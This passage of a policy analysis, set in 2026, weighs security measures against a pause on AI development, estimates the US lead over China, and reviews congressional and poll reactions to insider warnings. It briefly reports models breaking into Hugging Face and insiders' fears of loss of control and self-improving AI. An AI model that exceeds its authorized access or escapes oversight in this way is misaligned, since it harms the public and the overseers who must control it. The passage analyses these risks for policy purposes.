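An official who puts the danger at 10% should choose a halt if C is 5 and security if C is 30. The two cases differ only in the cost of falling behind China. If the official then comes to believe that the insiders are issuing warnings to attract business, and halves the estimate to 5%, security measures prevent an expected loss of 0.75 at a cost of 1, and a halt prevents an expected loss of 3 at a cost of 5 or 30. Inaction is now best in both cases, and only an official who thought a halt would cost less than 3 should still want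 one. At the higher costs, distrust of the insiders can therefore lead an official to do nothing, whereas concern about the race only shifts the choice from a halt to security.

Distrust has less effect on officials who want to stop theft anyway. If keeping American secrets from China is worth 2 in its own right, security is worth 15p + 1, which beats inaction even when p is zero. Trump can therefore consistently call the danger a hoax and support security measures. A halt becomes harder to justify, because when C is 5 the official now needs a p above 13%.

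For the same reason, a new security measure is weak evidence that officials listened to a warning. In November 2025, well before the warnings of 2026, senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a bipartisan bill on AI security. According to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025), it would require the National Security Agency to build a security framework for sensitive AI systems. Young's stated reason, in Giant FM's *U.S. Senators Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, was that foreign adversaries "race to steal and exploit cutting-edge AI systems".

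The cost of 1 may also be too low for defences that could stop a powerful state. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most companies at security level 2 or 3, while such defences need level 5. It estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and a huge investment. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that state-proof security would greatly slow the companies' work, including safety research. If security cost 5 instead of 1 and had no other benefit, it would beat inaction only when p was above 33%. Officials who call security cheap usually mean modest measures that would not stop China's best spies.

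### Danger from inside the company

Most insiders fear a loss of control, and protecting a company against theft does little to prevent that. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been stolen. If security measures cut the probability of catastrophe by 5% rather than 15%, an official with no other reason to want them needs a p above 20% to support them.

Many organisations that took the warnings seriously asked for regulation instead. On 16 September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they said that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" made it necessary for the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits of how companies develop models, including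 models used only internally.

Aschenbrenner answered part of this by calling security the first line of defence against uncontrolled AI as well, since a company can build and test a dangerous model on computers that have no connection to the outside world. A truly isolated system would have kept OpenAI's models away from Hugging Face, and OpenAI responded to the incident partly by locking down the research model. But a company that wants to sell a model cannot isolate it forever, and a model that behaves well in isolation may behave differently once it has customers and an internet connection.

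His other answer, that a longer lead leaves time for safety work, depends on someone being willing to use the time that way. A company two years ahead of China gains nothing in safety if it trains at full speed for those two years. At some point it has to give up some of its lead to be more cautious, which is what Amodei and Pachocki are asking for now. An official who supports security to preserve the lead, but refuses to give up any of it, has dropped the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that made security a safety measure.

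Some people in Washington have tried to solve the problem by broadening the meaning of security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI much as the government treats nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Agencies would define levels of hazard, including loss of control, and independent examiners would check the required safeguards from inside the companies. In November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they cited the Hugging Face break-in and discussed loss of control together with threats to national security. Calling these measures security can win support from politicians who would resist a safety rule. But a bill could still use the word in its narrower sense, and companies would then guard their models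 better without making them more reliable.

### Secrecy and later warnings

Strong security could also make the next warning less likely to reach the public. One reason Aschenbrenner wanted the government to help is that it can threaten people with prison for leaking secrets. Coxon's posts were mostly opinion and might have been legal even under such rules. But Pachocki's essay described how well OpenAI's own monitoring was working, and officials running a classified project could easily have stopped him from publishing it. Dividing staff into groups that may not share information would also hinder warnings, since an employee who sees that monitoring is failing might not know how quickly the next model is coming. Aschenbrenner himself lost his job after showing a document to outsiders, and under a regime like the one he proposed, someone who did the same with a classified document could go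 to prison.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) responds by proposing that a government project give staff ways to dissent from the start. Staff would have protected channels for raising concerns, and the project would have to report whenever it passed a set amount of computing power or detected a worrying ability. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. If the project's leaders honoured these measures, employees would have more power than they have now. Mahmood also wanted to protect whistleblowers, because exit contracts and confidentiality agreements keep researchers from telling officials about security holes. But his proposal covered only those who report security vulnerabilities, so it would not have helped someone worried about alignment.

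Even when protected channels work, they ensure only that someone in government hears a warning, and the people who hear it may want the project to succeed. After Coxon's public posts, members of Congress had to answer questions about the danger, but a confidential report to a project director would not put that kind of pressure on anyone.

### Whether security speeds up the race

Critics also say that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the race that officials fear. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to humanity's survival because the language of national security prevailed over that of protecting humanity as a whole. On this view, Aschenbrenner was helping to bring about the dangerous world he described. The concern has some basis, since in 2024 the US-China commission recommended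 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first, which goes far beyond guarding what companies already have.

Jordan makes a blunter version of this argument in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one, so fewer people would try. Better security makes the investment more rewarding and could therefore speed up development. This is true at the extreme, but American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars despite poor security, so the fear of theft evidently does not hold them back much. Making theft harder might attract some more investment, but probably not a significant amount compared with what they already spend.

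Aschenbrenner would reply that the race exists whether or not Americans talk about it, and that it is most dangerous when the two sides are nearly level. If security preserves the leader's advantage, it relieves the pressure on the leader. This argument holds only if China is pursuing the same goal. Lohn thinks the two countries are running different races, with American companies pursuing the most capable system whatever the cost while China tries to spread cheap models that are good enough for most uses. If he is right, ordinary protection against theft should not provoke anyone, but a secret American crash programme might convince Beijing that it needs one too.

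## Would a US pause hand the lead to China?

Whether the United States would lose its lead by pausing depends partly on how large that lead is. Published estimates range from about two months to about ten. They differ because researchers use different tests and because a gap in test scores is hard to convert into months.

### The size of the lead

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that by this measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Chinese companies have mostly led in open models. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026.

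The lag in months and the gap in points don't quite match. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Perhaps the frontier had begun to rise faster than its trend, or perhaps recent American releases had just opened a wide gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains why the lag is hard to measure. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst has to compare it with the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth lines through both countries' scores, and each choice gives a different lag.

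*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate in days. On 3 December, the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew only because another 29 days passed. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. Counting to that date would cut the lag to 52 days.

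Comparisons of scores vary even more. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, three behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December the same model had 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng explains the change in an article on why American models are ahead again (祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). American companies had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more questions that it keeps private. Qi thinks the new index is fairer because the ability that matters now is finishing long, difficult jobs without help.

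Some independent evidence supports that view. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

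Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap between American and Chinese models, though officials and newspapers like them. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. Bessent's remark that many Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones is just as hard to interpret. By Artificial Analysis's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 95% of the leader's score in October and 72% in December, even though the model had not changed.

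Three to seven months seems a reasonable estimate of the US lead in released models in late 2026, though the lead may be somewhat larger on difficult private tests. The true figure also depends on unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before they released anything, and this applies in both countries.

### How long a pause the lead would cover

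Suppose the American lead is G months and American companies pause for P months. Let v be the speed of Chinese progress during the pause, as a fraction of the usual American speed. The lead after the pause is G − vP months.

| American lead at the start | After a six-month pause, if v = 1 | After a six-month pause, if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | China leads by 3 months | The two are level |
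| 4 months | China leads by 2 months | US leads by 1 month |
| 7 months | US leads by 1 month | US leads by 4 months |
| 10 months | US leads by 4 months | US leads by 7 months |

So Bessent and Johnson are right about a long pause that binds only American companies. The pause in Sanders' bill, which depends on setting up a new federal department, would probably last longer than seven months. If China kept up its usual speed, it would be ahead by the end of the pause on all but the highest estimates of the US lead.

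A slowdown would erode the American lead more gradually than a halt. If American companies worked at a fraction u of their usual speed and Chinese companies at a fraction v of theirs, the lead would shrink by v − u months each month. With American companies at three-quarters speed and China at full speed, a three-month lead would last a year and a seven-month lead more than two years. If Chinese progress also slowed to three-quarters, because there was less American work to learn from, the lead would not shrink at all. Some officials answer Amodei as if he had asked for a halt, but he asked for a slower pace, and the argument about losing the lead is much weaker against that.

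### What keeps China close

Over three years, Chinese companies have roughly kept pace with the American frontier, so v has been close to 1 while they had American companies to follow. Nobody knows what v would be if the American companies stopped. It depends on how much of China's progress is independent of theirs.

Copying by distillation is the most disputed part, and American companies strengthened their defences against it in late summer 2026. The commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*) writes that three American security agencies also took up the issue. Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about two months, and some observers concluded that they could not advance without copying. Moonshot denied that its earlier Kimi K3 was a copy and credited its own architectural changes. She Zongming regards the release of K3.1 Pro after the defences were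 strengthened as a direct counterexample to the charge.

Moonshot's model is a fairly weak counterexample, since the company could have collected answers before the defences improved, and one model does not establish a trend. But both sides in this dispute accept that distillation can help a company catch up but not get ahead. During a US pause, Chinese companies could keep copying the last American models until they matched them, and after that they would have to make their own discoveries. Stealing a model's weights has the same limit, although it would close the gap overnight, whether or not American companies were pausing.

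Chips are the other constraint. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, considers this a much smaller obstacle. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he described a Chinese food delivery company that had linked 50,000 Huawei chips to train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which he judged to be a few months behind the leading American models. He argues that each American restriction has brought Chinese chipmakers money and customers they would not otherwise have had.

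Some of Graylin's other figures support the officials' critics less than he intends. He says that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI while China spends $50 billion to $80 billion and comes within 2% or 3% on tests, which he takes as a sign of American waste. But China has been able to stay close on less than a twelfth of the spending partly because it is cheap to follow, and it might have to spend more to lead. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds that China is more vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, and that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

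Chinese progress would therefore probably slow if American companies paused, but it would not stop. Qi raises the possibility that American models have begun to improve their successors, which could matter more than chips or copying. If that is why the gap widened in the autumn, a pause would hurt the United States more than the table suggests, because it would interrupt the process that was extending the lead.

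### What China is trying to build

Critics of the race argument say that Washington wrongly assumes China has the same aims as the US. Lohn thinks that China is racing to spread its models widely, and in April he warned the US-China commission against assuming that Beijing shares the American "fixation" on the frontier. China's internet filters keep American AI services out, and by then Chinese buyers had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell them.

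Government documents support much of this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds no mention of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of China's national AI strategy. The plan aims to get AI into ordinary industries, most urgently to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. According to Graylin, the targets are to have AI in about 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries used without any of them winning. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build general intelligence would require.

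Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". But he thinks the race could become real if each government prepares for it because it believes the other is already racing.

Some evidence does suggest that China wants to lead in AI and build general intelligence. In 2017 the Chinese government set itself the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In its current Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, it says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording noncommittal, which seems fair, but it goes further than the AI+ Initiative did. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general intelligence, though they have much less money for it than their US rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2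 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

DeepSeek's history also gives reason to doubt that official plans predict what Chinese companies will build. Graylin says the Chinese government hardly knew about the company until around January 2025, when it released models close to the best American ones. He takes this as evidence that Beijing has no master plan. If he is right, the omission of general intelligence from a government plan is weak evidence that Chinese companies won't build it. During a long American pause, a Chinese company could take the lead even if nobody in Beijing had decided to race.

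The critics have a better case on what losing the lead would mean. Officials talk as if the first country to build general intelligence would dominate the rest for good. Graylin doubts this because even a very intelligent system needs data and experiments to learn anything new, and those take time. If he is right, being a few months behind would not be a catastrophe for either country. But his argument applies equally to the insiders' fear that self-improving AI will quickly advance beyond human control, so accepting it also weakens the case for a pause.

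### Whether Beijing would stop as well

A joint pause would avoid most of this problem, since it would leave the gap between the two countries roughly unchanged. American officials usually assume that China would refuse. Graylin calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings in the debate, and points out that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or Europe. Its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release, and AI companies there are liable for the harm they cause. These rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own companies, but they govern releases and partly concern political messages, so they are weak evidence that it would halt training.

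Chinese officials did not publicly accept the September warnings. The Foreign Ministry complained of fear-mongering, and She Zongming mocked the American companies for making a show of calling for brakes while releasing one flagship model after another. A Chinese reader could easily suspect that the American companies, which were ahead, were asking everyone to stop at a moment that suited them.

The two governments have nevertheless talked about AI throughout 2026. Trump and Xi discussed possible guardrails in Beijing in May. In September negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and China officially described the exchanges as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, at a summit in Washington, the leaders agreed on their alert system for AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs,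 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that Xi promoted AI cooperation again before he met Trump in November. On 19 November the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". They also discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

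*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the planned US-China dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump objected to global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with its risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's remarks did not commit him to anything, and he may have expected Trump to refuse. Still, when Bessent says "the Chinese won't pause", he is predicting their response to an offer that Washington has not publicly made.

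A joint pause would freeze the gap, so China would lose by accepting such an offer if it expected to catch up within months, and gain if it expected to fall further behind. In early October, when its state press was celebrating a gap of 3%, Beijing had little reason to stop. The December figures give it more reason, if its officials believe them.

American rhetoric probably also affects whether a US pause would hand China the lead. Transformer reported on a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI action plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

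### What either side could check

The measures agreed so far mostly depend on each government's honesty. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. A country that reported an accident late could say it had not considered the accident serious. The promise about military decisions is even harder to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile launch whether a person approved it or merely watched.

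A limit on very large training runs would be easier to check, since these need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would want to know where the chips are. Lohn mentions a congressional proposal to collect location information from American AI chips, and thinks this is likely to be worth some sacrifices even though smugglers could evade it. It would not cover Huawei's chips unless Beijing agreed to something similar. As China replaces American chips with its own, Washington will find it harder to verify a Chinese pause without Beijing's help. Strict export controls widen the US lead, but by encouraging this shift they may also make an agreement harder to police.

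### Chip sales as a test of the argument

The administration loosened its export controls in late 2025 and has since let Chinese companies buy, under licence, Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one tier below the company's best. Officials would presumably not let China have such chips if they believed that the AI race would decide which country dominates the world.

Graylin thinks the H200 is probably twice as good as what Huawei makes, and that buying it might have helped Chinese companies catch up with American ones one to three months sooner. A pause of one to three months would shrink the US lead by roughly the same amount. An administration that was willing to risk that much of the lead for chip exports cannot easily argue that giving up the same amount for safety is unthinkable.

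While he was at the White House, Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. To him, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Some of his colleagues also doubted that general intelligence was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". This position is coherent, but it describes a contest for customers that could last decades and in which a company can survive a bad quarter. Bessent's warning that there is "no day after tomorrow" does not fit that kind of contest.

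The sales also achieved little. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent saw "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips. He said Trump had taken "a very firm line" by selling nothing better. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules and extended them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

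The new rules fit the race argument better than the old ones did. They also came during a scandal over spying allegations involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, so embarrassment may have shaped them as much as strategy did. AsiaOne reports that Bessent played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions and said the allegations had not come up when Trump met Xi. Enforcement remains a weak point, given the smuggling Lohn described and the shortage of money at the office meant to stop it.

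The record suggests that the administration wants to stay ahead of China but will give up some of its lead when it sees a commercial or diplomatic reason to. Governments treat most important goals this way. But that willingness is hard to reconcile with the claim that no risk from AI could justify losing a few months.

### What would change people's minds

Better measurement could change minds on both sides. Officials who oppose any slowdown because of China would have trouble objecting to a three-month one if American models stayed nine or ten months ahead on private tests through several Chinese releases. If Chinese companies kept matching the frontier within two months, even after American companies had blocked most copying, supporters of a pause would have to admit that v is close to 1 and that a long American halt would lose the lead.

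Chip orders are a useful sign of what China wants. Graylin's best evidence that the two countries have different goals is China's refusal to buy the H200. He says a country desperate to reach general intelligence would have bought even a slightly faster chip. He and Lohn would have reason to reconsider if Chinese companies began buying every chip they could get, or if Beijing pooled the country's computing power in one project.

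Officials would learn more about the prospects for a joint pause from an actual offer than from another forecast of Chinese intentions. Beijing could, for instance, invite inspectors to count the chips in one of its largest data centres, or propose a ceiling on training runs and accept the same checks that it asked of the United States. Such an offer would be hard to fake, and if Washington refused it, Bessent would need another reason for not slowing down. Washington could also make the offer first, and a Chinese refusal would then strengthen his case considerably. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

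## How party loyalty and talk of China affect belief in a warning

The argument about China can persuade people even if its premises are unsound, and party loyalty can lead them to accept or reject a warning without examining it. Both influences are easy to see in Congress, where members reacted to the September warnings roughly along party lines. They look much weaker among voters. Most Republicans in recent polls say AI is developing too fast, and most Americans put safety ahead of leading other countries when pollsters make them choose.

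### How Congress reacted

Within three days of Coxon's resignation, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Johnny Olszewski of Maryland told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency". Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties. eNCA reported that Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, promised to make AI a priority. But many Democrats were discussing plans for 2027 that depended on winning a majority, and Jeffries had not decided whether he wanted the committee.

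Republican leaders, who could have scheduled a vote, showed little urgency. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson thought fears of human extinction were overstated and said the companies "can self-police". John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned.

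Some Republicans broke with their leaders. Luna wanted a special session. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in sponsoring a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. But Moran is a cautious ally. He wrote after Coxon's resignation that "we need AI to flourish". Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring from the Senate, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

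The exceptions among Democrats were quieter. The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously. That lawmaker backed a select committee partly because committee staff would then not have to learn about AI.

Democrats and Republicans may have reacted differently to the insiders because Republicans were in power, which is a simpler explanation than a partisan difference in belief. Republicans held the White House and both chambers, so any demand for action was also a criticism of Republicans. A Democrat risked nothing by making that demand, but a Republican leader who agreed with it would have had to contradict the president and then produce a bill. One month of reactions is not enough to separate the effect of party from the effect of being in power.

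### Divisions inside the parties

The Republican Party has a populist wing that distrusts technology companies and a pro-industry wing that wants to remove obstacles for them. Fortune (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, was among more than 60 Trump loyalists who had asked for government testing of AI models before release. It also reports that many religious Christians regard AI as a "false god". Even so, in May Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had thought was settled.

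Sacks and Cruz speak for the pro-industry wing, and their arguments rely heavily on rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Cruz's announcement of a hearing on the AI race, in which he said that the way to win was to outpace China in innovation rather than to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz does not fit this wing entirely, since he was also helping with the bill by Thune and Klobuchar and said his committee was working towards a session to amend and approve AI legislation.

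The populists often reach the same conclusions as the insiders for different reasons. Hawley has described AI as working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", which is a complaint about wages and power. Someone who holds that view can vote for testing AI without believing that it might escape human control. The populists can therefore work with people on the left who distrust the same companies. On 15 September, Bannon and Sanders both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington.

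Democrats mostly agree that Congress should act, but they disagree on how far it should go. Sanders, an independent who works with them, and Casar want a pause. In Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026), Senator Mark Warner of Virginia calls Sanders' proposed moratorium on new data centres "idiocy", although he also warns AI companies of "the left and the right's pitchforks". Warner might object less to a pause in training than to a moratorium on data centres, but he clearly prefers to work with the industry.

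Democrats who agree about the danger also disagree about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Lori Trahan's bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte would make large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, but she accepted a three-year override of state laws on AI development as part of it. Some other Democrats and some AI safety campaigners dislike the bill because of the override. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes pre-emption if the federal standard is weak, and wants independent testing. A Democrat can therefore believe all of the insiders' warnings and still vote against the most comprehensive bill that responds to them.

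### What the public already thought

The public favoured slower AI development well before September. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling group linked to the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults, and 64% answered "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

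The break-in at Hugging Face, the July petition, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all happened between those two surveys. The questions were not identical, so the surveys could have missed a modest change, but they show no surge of alarm. Other polls changed only slightly. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was harming society, up from 36% a month earlier. Gallup (2026) had found that attitudes became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The warnings seem to have changed what Congress talked about more than what the public believed.

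Support for a slowdown depends on how the pollster words the question. In September 2026 the polling company Verasight found 63% in favour of slowing AI down and 5% in favour of speeding it up. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. A year before its September 2026 poll, Verasight had told 1,509 adults that "some experts" wanted a temporary pause, until rules were stricter, in work on AI that could beat people at most tasks, and asked whether they supported the idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour and 16% against. The wording probably increased support, because it credited the idea to experts, called the pause temporary, and did not mention China or any other drawback.

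Fewer people support harsher measures. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) asked 1,477 people whether the development, training and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", and about 41% said yes. The sample favored the Republican Party, rating it 5.4 out of 7 on average against 2.5 for the Democrats, so a national sample might have answered differently. Still, this is substantial support for a total stop in a Republican-leaning sample, two years before the insiders' loudest warnings.

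CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei and Pachocki asked for. The Verasight result suggests that many people would also accept a pause like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill if it were described to them as temporary.

### How a party cue works

Most voters and legislators have no time to study AI alignment. A party cue is a signal from a trusted party or its leader about what to think of something people have not examined. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated the effect of party cues in experiments published in 2003. American students judged a welfare plan mainly by which party they were told supported it, even when the plan was much harsher or more generous than that party would normally favor.

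Following a politician's cue can be reasonable. Suppose two voters both think there is a 50% chance that the danger from AI is real, and then hear the president call it a hoax. The first voter thinks he would say this 90% of the time if the danger were imaginary but only 30% of the time if it were real, and so should lower the estimate to 25%. The second thinks he would say it 90% of the time in either case, and so should stay at 50%. Their estimates now differ because they trust the president differently, even though neither has heard any other new evidence about AI.

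Trump's post of 14 September was a very explicit cue, inviting his supporters to treat the warnings as another attack by his political enemies. He called the fear of AI destroying humanity "no different from RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA" and listed it alongside his two impeachments. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to the full text.

Several polls from the summer and autumn of 2026 break down answers by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken from 18 to 21 September on how serious the risks are. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July and early August. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after the "hoax" post.

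| What people said | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% |
| Confident that AI acts in the public interest | Rutgers | 44% | 56% |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers | 62% | 57% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% |

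The parties differ widely on Trump and in how worried they are, but by only five to seven points on strict regulation and on putting safety first. These small gaps come from weaker surveys than Labow's. The Rutgers researchers used a non-random online sample, and *Trump and AI* has a margin of error of four points overall and a larger one for each party. But the two surveys agree, and the pattern is what one would expect if even sceptics are willing to support a rule that seems to have few drawbacks.

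Feelings about AI itself do seem to depend on which party is in power. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the two parties' figures had almost exactly swapped, while overall confidence had hardly changed. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures opinion every day, dates the crossover to December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It hypothesizes that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in government. If so, a Democratic president could make Republicans more suspicious of AI again without any change in the technology.

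Party views on government surveillance showed a similar reversal. In 2006, under a Republican president, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much telephone data the government was collecting. Democrats, whose party then held the White House, were by that time more willing than Republicans to accept surveillance.

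### Whether AI safety is becoming a party issue

Surveys taken after Trump's post suggest that Republicans did not simply follow his lead on safety, although no pollster seems to have asked the same people before and after it. In the two days after the post, 73% of Republican voters still put safety ahead of innovation. Only 28% of them thought that Trump did too, and 42% thought he put innovation first. Two weeks later, more than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

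One reason may be that Trump's message to Republicans kept changing. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' petition, he suggested further controls on AI development, according to Semafor. In September he called the danger a hoax, and two weeks later he hosted the companies for a voluntary accord on reviewing their models. A loyal Republican could have found support for almost any view in what he said and did. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were not sure whether they approved of his AI policy, compared with 10% of Democrats.

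Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI either. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Republicans trailed on every other subject in that poll. In Labow's survey, which offered more options, 39% said they trusted neither party.

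Political ideology also made no clear difference to support for AI regulation in a survey of seven countries, including the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Those who saw AI as a high risk and those who knew more about it were more supportive. Trust in government or technology companies made no clear difference. The statement is so general that it is easy to agree with, and the combined result for all seven countries could conceal a partisan divide in one of them. Still, it matches the narrow American gap on strict regulation.

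AI has partly become a partisan issue. Democratic voters are more alarmed than Republicans, and each side's confidence in the technology now depends on which party governs, but both still want much the same rules. That agreement could weaken if Republican leaders attacked regulation consistently for a year or two while Democratic leaders campaigned for it. In September 2026 the Republicans Hawley, Moran and Obernolte were promoting bills with Democratic partners, so Republican voters could disagree with Trump and still side with lawmakers from their own party.

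### Whether mentioning China reduces support

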